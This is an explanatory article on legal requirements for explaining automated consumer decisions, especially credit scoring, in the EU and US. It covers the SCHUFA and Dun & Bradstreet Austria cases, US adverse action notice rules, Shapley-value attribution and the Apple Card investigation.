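# Explainability and transparency requirements for consumer-facing automated systems in the EU and the US

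## What transparency and explanation mean in consumer law

Explainability and transparency requirements legally require companies to tell people about the automated systems they use on them. In consumer markets, they apply to lenders that score applicants, shops that set personal prices, platforms that rank posts, and makers of cars and household devices that collect data. Much of the law concerns automated decisions, which are decisions about a person that software makes, or that a human makes while giving real weight to software output. Each statute defines these decisions differently. The oldest duties date from US credit law of the 1970s. In the EU, the main source is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024 adds to it. Neither the EU nor the US has one statute that covers the whole field.

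### One refused loan

A German woman, called OQ in court papers, was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and outlined "in broad terms" how it calculates scores. It refused to disclose the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy, and added that its clients make the decisions. Nathan Genicot reports in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) that the score was 85.96%. OQ could not tell from that number which entry had counted against her or how far she was from approval.

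Someone in her position could learn a good deal more:

- The lender could tell her that a scoring model played a part in the decision. That is a notice of use.
- The agency could describe in general terms how the model works and what data it uses. That is a system description, and it is the same for every applicant.
- Either company could tell her why the model produced this result for her, for instance that two late payments counted most against her. That is an individual explanation.
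- Either could tell her what would have had to be different for the result to change, which is a counterfactual explanation.

SCHUFA gave OQ her result and a description of the system that had little detail. The timing of an explanation also matters. *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (Loredan, 2026) places global explanations, which cover the model as a whole, before the decision, and local explanations, which cover a single result, after it.

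*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) makes the case for counterfactuals in data protection law. In its example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 a year and says that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. A counterfactual describes a change to the applicant's characteristics, ideally as small as possible, that would have produced the score the applicant wanted. The company can give this explanation without publishing the model, which is much of its appeal to firms with trade secrets. The paper concedes that several counterfactuals usually exist and that the closest one is not always the most useful, since a person may be able to raise her income but not change her age. The explanation also holds only for the current model, so a lender that replaces its model next month may refuse her even at £45,000.

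How a company produces these explanations depends on the model. A decision tree works through a series of branching questions, so staff can trace the path from income, employment and credit history to the refusal and read the reasons off it, as Douglas (2025) points out in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*. Many models are too complex for that, and the company then needs a post-hoc explanation. A second algorithm computes this approximate explanation after the decision, either by estimating which inputs mattered or by searching for a counterfactual. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) showed in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that different post-hoc algorithms can identify different factors for the same person and the same model. The bank chooses the algorithm, and its interests conflict with those of an applicant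 it has refused.

### Who hears it, and what there is to say

A company may have a duty to give information to the consumer, to a regulator, or to another company. The AI Act imposes all three duties. The developer of a high-risk AI system (a category that includes credit scoring) must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give instructions to the deployer, the business that uses the system on people. The deployer must in turn give an explanation to the person affected. A regulator can receive weights and source code in confidence and compare thousands of decisions, whereas an applicant sees only one result and cannot tell from it whether the model refuses women more often than men. But documentation held by a regulator would not have helped OQ work out which entry to dispute.

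Writers define these terms inconsistently. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary risk framework that the US standards agency NIST is now revising, uses transparency for what happened in a system, explainability for how, and interpretability for why. Other writers divide the terms differently, and *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that people often use interpretability and explainability interchangeably. A simpler division is more useful for consumer law. Explainability is a property of the system, what its design allows anyone to know, while transparency concerns the company's conduct, what it must disclose. SCHUFA knew its factors and weights and withheld them, so OQ's problem was one of transparency. A lender willing to publish everything about a large neural network could still be unable to give an applicant a useful reason for its decision, which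 would be a problem of explainability.

In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new credit score that consumers can calculate themselves from published criteria, as Fiedler (2026) describes in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*. The old score used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?* SCHUFA calls the new score the world's first completely transparent credit score. In June, however, vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, reported cases of people whose rating had dropped from excellent to good or lower although, they said, their finances had not changed. One of them called the drop neither transparent nor justified. The cases come from complaints to advice centres, so they do not show how common the problem is. They do show that a person can have the whole formula and still not know why the agency thinks it is the right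 one.

The consumer federation vzbv also proposes to legislators that when a lender or other company refuses a contract or offers worse terms because of a score, it should have to tell the consumer what the score was, who computed it and what role the score played. Credit agencies would have to disclose how strongly each factor counted and whether it raised or lowered the score.

### Why require disclosure at all

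One answer is that companies owe people an explanation as a matter of respect. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) argues that people deserve explanations when choices significantly affect them and they do not understand those choices. The legal scholar Daniel Solove made a related point about databases in 2001, when he wrote that it is dehumanizing for people to be powerless, with no meaningful part in decisions about them. On this view, companies owe the explanation even if it changes nothing. But respect gives lawmakers little help with drafting, because it does not settle whether OQ should get a sentence or forty pages.

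Contesting errors is a more demanding purpose. Wachter and colleagues list it among three aims of an explanation, alongside understanding the decision and learning how to get a better one next time. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who sees "a clear relationship" between the GDPR's rights to contest, correct and erase and the individual transparency it requires. OQ believed that some of her data were wrong, and to contest them she needed to know which entries had affected the result and to be told the truth about it. Bordt and colleagues warn that a company expecting a challenge has reason to give an explanation that makes its decision harder to attack.

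Requiring explanations can also discourage discrimination. A US Senate committee argued in 1976 that lenders would hold back from discriminating only if they knew they had to explain their refusals. This requirement works best against crude and deliberate bias. A model can disadvantage a group through a factor that looks innocent, and the lender can then truthfully give that factor as its reason. Finding such a pattern takes data on many applicants, which is an argument for disclosure to regulators as well. According to NIST, a transparent system is not necessarily fair, but it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system is fair.

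The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is the institution most closely associated with the market argument. Under its long-standing test, a company deceives when it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. People who know how a product treats their data or sets their price can shop elsewhere, provided they get the information before they commit and have an alternative. Borrowers, for example, can compare lenders but do not choose the agency that scores them.

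Finally, public accountability concerns people who never applied for the loan, such as journalists, researchers, legislators and voters. NIST states that "accountability presupposes transparency". A system description serves this purpose better than private letters to refused applicants, because outsiders can read it and debate whether the rules are acceptable.

Policy documents also cite trust as a reason for explanations, but this argument is weaker. Bordt and colleagues observe that explanations build trust between people who deal with each other repeatedly and can check what they are told. An applicant who gets one letter from a bank has no such repeated contact and cannot check the bank's explanation.

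Babic and Cohen (2024) reject the growing consensus that machine learning must be explainable. They argue that the law should not require explanations because current methods often cannot help a person plan, reveal the actual reasons behind a decision or support moral or legal judgments about it. This objection applies most strongly to post-hoc explanations and much less to a notice of use, which requires no insight into the model. Companies also object to disclosure because it could reveal trade secrets, compromise other customers' privacy and help applicants game the score. A separate body of studies examines whether disclosures help consumers.

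### Two legal traditions

EU law starts from the person whose data a company uses. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data as a right in itself, and the GDPR applies that right across nearly every industry. Its duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data. When a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, the controller must disclose the automated process and give "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the law permits the decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can also demand review by a human with the authority to change the result. Scholars argued for years over whether these rules create a right to an explanation, until a case about a refused phone contract in Austria brought the question to the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU). OQ's case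 settled a narrower point. The credit-scoring company SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied scores, and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had produced OQ's score, so neither would have had to explain anything. The CJEU closed that gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it.

Congress has passed no general counterpart to the GDPR. It has instead regulated particular sectors and transactions, beginning with the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, and several states have since added broader laws. Within their sectors, these federal statutes can be more concrete than the GDPR. Had OQ lived in the US, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would have entitled her to her score and the key factors that had lowered it, regardless of how a lender later used the score. Genicot, writing for Verfassungsblog, recommends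 this feature to EU regulators. Outside those sectors, the FTC relies on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits elsewhere do not outweigh. This power covers almost any industry, but it mostly lets the FTC act against misleading claims, material omissions and harmful conduct, and does not require every company to explain its model.

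### What governments had written by 2023, and since

In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) identified common themes in EU, US and UK strategy papers, reports, laws and technical standards on explainable AI from 2018 onwards. They compared these themes with research on how explanations work in practice. They concluded that the documents relied on coarse notions of explanation and treated it mainly as a way to manage risk, with little benefit for the people who receive the explanations.

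Nannini and colleagues found no clear requirements in either the GDPR or the draft AI Act to give end users explanations, and the draft was getting weaker. A European Parliament committee had proposed a right to explanation in September 2022, but the text that member states' representatives presented that November omitted it. In the US, defence research funding had launched the field of explainable AI, and NIST had published detailed papers on it in 2021, but little of that detail appeared in NIST's 2023 risk framework. The UK's data protection regulator had produced the most thorough guidance of the three jurisdictions, but none of it was binding. The wording was loose in all three. For example, "end user" could mean either the bank clerk using the system or the applicant. The researchers feared that companies with this much discretion would choose the cheapest explanation that looked compliant.

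The review is partly out of date, because the AI Act as adopted does contain a right to explanation, in Article 86. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) finds that right structurally weak on enforceability and accountability, however. The review also covered only AI policy documents from 2018 onwards, so it missed the US credit statutes, which had for decades required lenders to give reasons. Its description of American law as focused on research, with few obligations, is therefore too pessimistic for credit.

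The complaint about vagueness has held up better. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) found that the AI Act sets no tangible thresholds for transparency. A wider policy overview, *Transparent AI* (2025), concluded that many regulations call for transparency, but few define a "sufficient" explanation and most do not specify how to measure one. Researchers have begun to fill in the detail themselves. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) translates the Act's provisions into properties such as faithfulness to the model and ranks explanation methods against them, with the caveat that a high rank does not guarantee compliance. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives separate grades for a country's transparency requirements, its support for explanation methods and its provision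 for lay readers, so a government can score well on documentation and still get the lowest grade for what an ordinary applicant could understand.

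## Loan refusals in the United States: the duty to state reasons

A US lender that refuses someone a loan must give the applicant the reasons or tell them that they can request the reasons. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, the rules that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes under it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds a separate duty for anyone who turns a person down because of a credit report. A lender can meet both duties in one letter, the adverse action notice, but the two statutes require it to include different information.

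### Why Congress wanted reasons

The FCRA, passed in 1970, required lenders to disclose that a credit report had contributed to a refusal, but not what in the report had counted against the applicant. Representative Leonor Sullivan wrote in 1975 that many refused applicants went to the credit bureau and found nothing in their record that anyone could consider adverse. Her remarks are in the White House's *H.R. 6516* (1976), the file on the bill that required lenders to give their reasons.

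Congress had passed ECOA in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. The new bill extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. Sullivan's proposal to add a right to reasons failed in committee on an 18–18 tie, but the Senate included such a right in its version and the House accepted it.

The House committee had found refusals that made little business sense. Some lenders cut people off at about 65, yet figures from the retailer Montgomery Ward showed that customers aged 65 and over had 0.15% of their balances six to eight months overdue, against 0.93% for customers under 25. The Senate committee's deterrence argument applies well to such policies because they are hard to defend in writing. That committee also expected reasons to educate people. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit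 Opportunity Act*, a Consumer Compliance Outlook article for bank compliance staff, quotes its examples of what an applicant might learn: that they had lived in the area only a short time, had recently changed jobs or already had too much debt.

The federal Office of Consumer Affairs also argued, in a memo in the White House file, that someone who knows the reason for a refusal can check whether the underlying information is accurate and use the FCRA to correct it. Critics in Congress objected to the cost of written notices. The office replied that nearly all the lenders concerned already had to send a notice under the FCRA, so adding the reasons would cost them almost nothing. Congress made a concession to the smallest lenders, which may give their reasons orally if they handle no more than 150 applications a year.

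### Who must send a notice, and when

ECOA places the duty to state reasons on the creditor. *Scope of prohibition*, the section of the U.S. Code that contains the duty, gives the creditor 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of the decision. If the decision is an adverse action, the creditor can either send the reasons automatically or send a notice that the applicant has 60 days to request them. Under the second option, the creditor must provide the reasons within 30 days of a request, but only if the applicant makes one.

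Adverse action includes refusing credit, revoking it, changing the terms of an existing arrangement, and refusing to lend in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested. If a lender offers a smaller loan than the applicant wanted, for example, and the applicant does not accept within 90 days, the lender must send a notice unless it already sent one with the offer, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook. Refusing a customer in default additional credit on an existing account is not an adverse action.

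The duty can also apply to informal enquiries. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notice rules, covers people who ask in advance whether they would qualify. If the lender evaluates their information, decides against them and tells them so, it has refused an application and must send a notice. Under the commentary, a lender that had enough data to decide cannot give "incomplete application" as its reason.

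The FCRA applies to many more businesses. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) notes that it covers any person who takes adverse action based even partly on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers. The law can therefore help drivers whose car data reach an insurer through such a report. If the business used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, in order of importance. It can normally list up to four factors, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. According to a Federal Reserve compliance document, the notice must also include, among other things, the name and address of the agency that supplied the report, the right to a free copy, and a statement that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it.

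A lender cannot meet its ECOA duty by sending only this information. If it refused someone because of unpaid debts in a credit report, it must name the debts as the reason, not just say that it consulted a report. According to the CFPB commentary, even the key factors behind the credit score do not count as reasons for the refusal, because the score may be only one of the things the lender considered.

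### What counts as a specific reason

The statute requires "specific reasons" without defining them. Regulation B adds that they must be the principal reasons, a standard that Colorado's draft rules on automated decisions also use. In a passage reproduced on the banking forum BankersOnline, the regulation bars lenders from stating only that the applicant fell short of their internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. An American lender that gave OQ only her score would have broken this rule.

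Under the CFPB commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must list "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see how that relates to repaying a loan. When a lender first scores an application and then has an employee assess it, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score fell in a grey area and the employee then refused the loan, the reasons must come from both stages. There is no fixed number of reasons, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help.

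The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", and it does not have to give a counterfactual, such as how long a period would have been enough. The notice explains the individual decision, but in little detail.

### From points to reasons

Regulation B developed alongside the points scorecard, which is still the easiest model to explain. The lender awards points for each factor, adds them up and approves anyone who reaches a pass mark. Every applicant loses points somewhere, so the lender needs a way to decide which losses were the principal reasons for a refusal. The CFPB commentary describes two methods. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average, calculated either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants.

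The choice can change the answer. In an invented example, a lender scores applicants on three factors: card utilisation (the share of their card limits they are using), length of credit history, and recent inquiries (how often lenders have lately checked their credit). Applicants need at least 138 points to pass. One applicant scores 60 and is refused.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average of those who barely passed | Shortfall |
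|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 20 | 70 | 50 | 55 | 35 |
| Length of history | 15 | 30 | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| Recent inquiries | 25 | 45 | 20 | 40 | 15 |

Card utilisation is the first reason under both methods. The second is recent inquiries if the lender compares the applicant with everyone, and length of history if it compares them with people who barely passed. Both answers are lawful. With only three factors, the lender could list them all, and the methods would change only their order. With fifteen factors, the choice of method can determine which ones the lender tells the applicant about.

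The comparison with people who barely passed seems more useful, since it shows what separates the applicant from approval. But neither comparison shows the applicant how to get approved. If this applicant raised their utilisation points to the overall average of 70, they would have 110 points and still be 28 short.

### Shapley values: when the points do not add up

In many newer models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so lenders have no separate points to compare. They can instead use a post-hoc method called Shapley-value attribution, based on an idea the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the factors are the players, and the amount to divide is the difference between the model's prediction for the applicant and its average prediction for a reference group.

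Suppose, in another invented example, that a model predicts a 4% risk of default for the reference group and 19% for the applicant. The lender has 15 percentage points to explain, and proceeds as follows:

1. It starts from the reference group's values and its 4% risk.
2. It switches in the applicant's own values one factor at a time and records how far the prediction moves at each switch.
3. It repeats this for every possible order of the factors.
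4. It averages the movements for each factor. That average is the factor's Shapley value.

In this model, the applicant's recent inquiries add 3 points whenever they enter. Heavy card use raises the predicted risk more for someone with a short credit history, so the points for utilisation and history depend on which enters first. If utilisation enters first, it adds 4 points and history then adds 8. If history enters first, it adds 2 and utilisation then adds 10. Each sequence occurs in half of the six possible orders, so utilisation averages 7 points and history 5. With the 3 for inquiries, the total is 15.

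A simpler test that changes one factor at a time from the reference group would have given 4 points to utilisation, 2 to history and 3 to inquiries. It would have ranked inquiries above history and left 6 of the 15 points unexplained. Shapley's method splits those 6 points equally between the two factors that together produce them.

In general, for a model with n factors, the Shapley value of factor i is

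φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other factors, |S| is the number of factors in the set, and v(S) is the average prediction when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference group's. The last bracket is the movement when factor i joins the set. The fraction before it is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. Three factors have six orders, but twenty have about 2.4 quintillion, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or takes shortcuts that suit the type of model.

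On a plain scorecard, the order in which factors are considered makes no difference, so the Shapley values are the shortfalls in the table above. The applicant loses 50, 15 and 20 points when the reference group is all applicants, and 35, 30 and 15 when it is those who barely passed. Shapley attribution thus generalises the two official methods and has the same problem, because someone still has to choose the reference group.

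The method also mixes one person's values with other people's, which can create applicants who could not exist, such as someone with a two-year credit history and a ten-year-old mortgage. The model's predictions for these applicants may mean little. Bordt and colleagues found that other post-hoc methods may rank the factors differently.

Regulation B does not settle whether approximate explanations of a model's decisions are good enough. The CFPB commentary accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either of the two methods it describes. Both methods require separate points for each factor, so it is hard to see how a lender whose model doesn't assign them would prove the similarity. The reasons must still be accurate, but the commentary contains no test of accuracy for an approximation.

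### The Apple Card complaint

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him a limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference, and the entrepreneur blamed a "black box" algorithm that he said discriminated against women. One of Apple's co-founders replied that the same had happened to him and his wife. Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits to match their husbands' within days.

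For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services read several thousand pages of records, interviewed complainants and ran a regression analysis on nearly 400,000 applications that New Yorkers submitted between the card's launch and the first complaints. The analysis showed that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics got similar results. The department found no evidence of intentional discrimination or of disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral policy puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

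The bank could also explain the system's decisions. At the request of the New York State Department of Financial Services, it identified the factors behind its decision on every person who had complained to the department, including credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage. The department concluded that the bank had caused confusion by not telling the complainants any of this, and that it could have reduced that confusion.

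The bank had probably not broken any duty to explain. The department read federal law as requiring lenders to explain refusals, but not the amount or terms of the credit they grant. This reading is slightly too narrow, because the statute also covers a refusal to lend substantially the amount requested. But people who apply for a credit card do not usually request a particular limit, so giving them a low one does not refuse a request. A woman whose limit was a twentieth of her husband's could therefore have had less right to an explanation than someone the bank had turned down.

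The finding on discrimination is solid given the size of the data set, but it assumes that credit characteristics are a fair basis for comparison. The department itself warned that income, assets and credit history reflect past discrimination, and that a lender can perpetuate that discrimination while complying with the law.

Goldman Sachs and Apple improved their explanations. They published a system description covering the data the bank uses, and in June 2020 they started a programme for refused applicants called Path to Apple Card. Invited applicants receive a list of steps, such as paying down card debt or settling overdue balances, and the bank approves them if they complete the programme. This comes close to a counterfactual explanation, and the promise of approval should protect applicants if the bank changes its model. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly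 5,000 had received a card.

### Two circulars and their withdrawal

Lenders had meanwhile begun to ask how the duty applied to machine learning. In its first answer, a blog post summarised by Consumer Compliance Outlook, the CFPB pointed to the flexibility of Regulation B. The agency said lenders did not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so they could name one even if its connection with credit was obscure.

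The CFPB's tone had changed by the time it issued *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). There it took the position that a lender must give specific reasons for a refusal even if its model is too complex for the lender to identify those reasons accurately. A lender therefore cannot lawfully use a model to refuse people if it cannot explain the model's refusals.

The CFPB publishes sample notices with a checklist of common reasons, such as "Unable to verify credit references" on form C-1. Lenders may use the form, but in Circular 2023-03 the CFPB warned them not to tick the closest reason when the real one is missing from the list. If an algorithm turned someone down because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. If a lender cut a customer's limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too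 vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or the goods. In 2008 the FTC accused the card company CompuCredit of cutting limits for customers who used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

The CFPB's circular also argued that naming a factor precisely matters more because lenders need not explain how it relates to credit, a rule that had seemed to give them flexibility. This is the better reading, because an applicant who sees "type of shop" on a notice can object to it, while "purchasing history" gives them nothing to dispute.

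The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, under new leadership. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* lists them among nearly 70 guidance documents that the agency revoked that month. The withdrawal affects lenders' duties less than it may appear to, because Circular 2023-03 itself stated that such circulars impose no legal requirements, and most of its argument quoted rules that remain in force. ECOA still requires lenders to give specific reasons. Regulation B requires them to give the principal reasons, and its commentary requires those reasons to describe the factors the lender actually used. The notes to the sample forms still state that a lender does not comply by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor". None of these texts contains an exception for complex models.

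Lenders lost a clear statement of how the CFPB would apply the rules to machine learning, along with its worked examples. A lender could now more easily argue that "income" is specific enough for a refusal based on profession, though that argument would be hard to reconcile with the commentary. The CFPB circular listed state attorneys general, banking regulators and the FTC among the other enforcers, and applicants can sue under ECOA themselves.

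### Regulation B in 2026

The CFPB has since amended Regulation B twice. Its summary of the amendments, in *12 CFR Part 1002*, mentions no change to adverse action notices, but the earlier one affects what people can do with the reasons they receive. That rule, published on 22 April 2026, removes the "effects test" from the regulation and states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact claims. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency adopted the rule as proposed after about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The federal audit office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (GAO, 2026), gives the effective date as 21 July 2026.

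The legislative history is some evidence against the CFPB's new reading. In its 1975 report on the bill (in the White House file), the House committee wrote that it did not intend to restrict the use of population statistics as proof of discrimination under the effects test. It was commenting on a clause that was left out of the final law, so this does not settle the question, but the committee evidently expected the test to apply to credit.

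The change matters when a lender's stated reason is true but does not reveal an unequal effect. Suppose a lender refuses a woman because her credit history is short, and its scoring of credit history excludes far more women than men. Under the effects test, she could have started a claim from that reason and supported it with statistics on other applicants. Under the CFPB's new reading, ECOA gives her no claim unless the lender meant to discriminate. New York's regulator tested the Apple Card for disparate impact under both state and federal law, and the federal rule does not change New York's statute.

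The second amendment, of 1 May 2026, removes the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report on small-business credit. A small business can still get the reasons for its own refusal, but the CFPB will no longer collect them across lenders, which might have revealed a pattern.

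## A refused phone contract in Austria: the GDPR right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman, called CK in court papers, because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. CK spent years trying to find out how the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had assessed her. Unlike the FCRA, the GDPR does not specify which facts about a credit score a company must disclose. Her case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the EU recognised a right to an explanation under the GDPR.

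### Ten euros a month

Dun & Bradstreet gave CK some information, but it made the refusal harder to understand. The company sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. Yet according to the assessment that reached the phone operator, she apparently could not afford €10 a month.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell CK more. The company challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already disclosed. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the GDPR, because it had neither given CK meaningful information nor adequately explained why it could not. That decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, declined to enforce it. The city considered that the company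 had already done enough, although the company had sent CK nothing since the ruling.

CK then sued the city. The Vienna Administrative Court had to work out what the duty to give "meaningful information" required in practice, so it appointed an expert. The expert concluded that CK should receive the personal data behind each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she had scored on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The company would also have to supply other people's results so that she could check this information by comparison. According to Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), an adviser to the EU Court of Justice, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the expert wanted at least 25 comparable cases from about the same time, with the names left in.

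This disclosure would have exposed both the company's formula and the finances of 25 other people. In February 2022, the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much disclosure the GDPR required.

### Four articles and a recital

The GDPR deals with explanations in several places, and none of them is complete.

Articles 13 and 14 require a controller to inform people without waiting for a request. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, as credit agencies mostly do. Article 15 gives people a right of access, so they can ask at any time what data a controller holds on them and how it uses that data. If the controller makes automated decisions of the kind described in Article 22, all three articles require it to disclose that fact and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance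 and expected consequences of the processing for the person.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

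That list does not include an explanation. The right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only among the safeguards recommended in Recital 71, part of the introductory text that gives the reasons for the law. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but do not create duties by themselves, so companies could argue that they owed people only a general description of the system, with nothing about their own case.

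### Did the right exist?

The academic dispute began in 2016, two years before the GDPR applied. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* that the new law would let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. Their best argument, based on the word "meaningful", is that people learn very little from an account of a model's logic unless it shows how inputs relate to predictions, for example which features matter most and whether belonging to a minority makes a loan less likely. They wrote for machine learning researchers and spent more time on what such a duty would require of models than on proving that the duty existed.

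Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist...* (2017) that the binding text provides only for an explanation of how a system generally works, not of a particular decision. The drafting history supported this reading. In 2014 the European Parliament had proposed putting a right to an explanation in the article itself, but the final negotiations left it in the recital. They also argued that the information required by Articles 13 and 14 cannot concern the reasons for a decision, because a controller must give it before deciding anything. Since Article 15 uses identical words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, they argued, it should mean the same thing. German case law also supported them, as the country's highest civil court had held in 2014, under the previous data protection law, that SCHUFA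 could keep its scoring formula secret.

The three did want legislators to write the right to an explanation into the law properly, and feared that people would otherwise rely on a protection they didn't have.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, usually someone without technical training who wants to use their other rights. A person cannot contest a decision without some idea of the reasons for it. They also disputed the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. Many models always return the same output for the same input, so a sufficiently full description of such a model, together with the applicant's data, already explains the individual result.

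Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé (2017) preferred to speak of a right to "legibility", which requires that people can understand the data and the algorithm without help. They read Articles 13, 14, 15 and 22 together, and noted that a request under Article 15 can come after the decision, when there is a result to explain. They also argued that trade secrets should not normally defeat the request. The EU's trade secrets directive offers some support for this, since under its recitals it should not affect people's right of access to their data.

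Margot Kaminski's *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019) shifted attention from the GDPR's articles to how data protection law works in practice. Recitals and official guidelines may not bind companies, but the regulators who impose fines follow them, and so do many courts. In guidelines adopted in 2017, national data protection authorities told companies to find simple ways to convey the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it. A company that ignored the guidelines because they were not formally law would have taken a considerable risk.

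Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had the better case on the text and drafting history. Legislators who debated a right, took it out of an article and left it in a recital presumably did not want to make it binding. But the CJEU also gives great weight to a provision's purpose, and on that point the three scholars' critics had the stronger argument, because a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who has to guess at the reasons for it.

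### When a score is the decision

Before the CJEU could reach that question, it had to settle whether Dun & Bradstreet had made a decision at all. The agency could argue that it had not, because it had only produced a score and the phone operator had refused the contract. SCHUFA had used the same defence against OQ, and in December 2022 the president of the CJEU suspended CK's case until the court had decided OQ's.

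In December 2023, the CJEU held in OQ's case that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when lenders rely on it as heavily as they did there. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. As Richard de la Tour summarises the test, the scoring agency makes the decision where a third party "draws strongly" on its score to establish, implement or end a contract.

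This ruling made the agency, which knows the model, responsible for explaining it to people like OQ. It also brought the scoring under Article 22, which the CJEU reads as a prohibition with three exceptions, so the agency can lawfully produce the score only if one of them applies. The court left the German judges to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

The test is hard to apply, however, because whether an agency has made an automated decision depends on how the company receiving its score uses it. One bank may refuse everyone below a fixed number, while another treats the same score as one consideration among many and has an employee look at the file. The agency may not know how a particular bank uses the score, and the applicant almost certainly doesn't. A lender also has a motive to add some human involvement, since Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated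 processing. Article 86 of the AI Act narrows this gap by covering some decisions that involve a human.

The Vienna court told the CJEU in January 2024 that OQ's case had not answered its own questions, and CK's case resumed.

### What the agency must explain

In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU first compared the GDPR's language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese versions require "useful" information about the logic, the Romanian requires "relevant" information, and the Spanish and Polish require something closer to "significant" information. The word used in the English and German versions can mean both intelligible and valuable. The Court held that these meanings complement each other. It treated "logic" the same way, since the Czech version refers to procedure and the Polish to principles. People are therefore entitled to all relevant information on the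 procedure and principles by which software used their data to reach a specific result. Under Article 12 of the GDPR, the information must also be concise and easy to understand.

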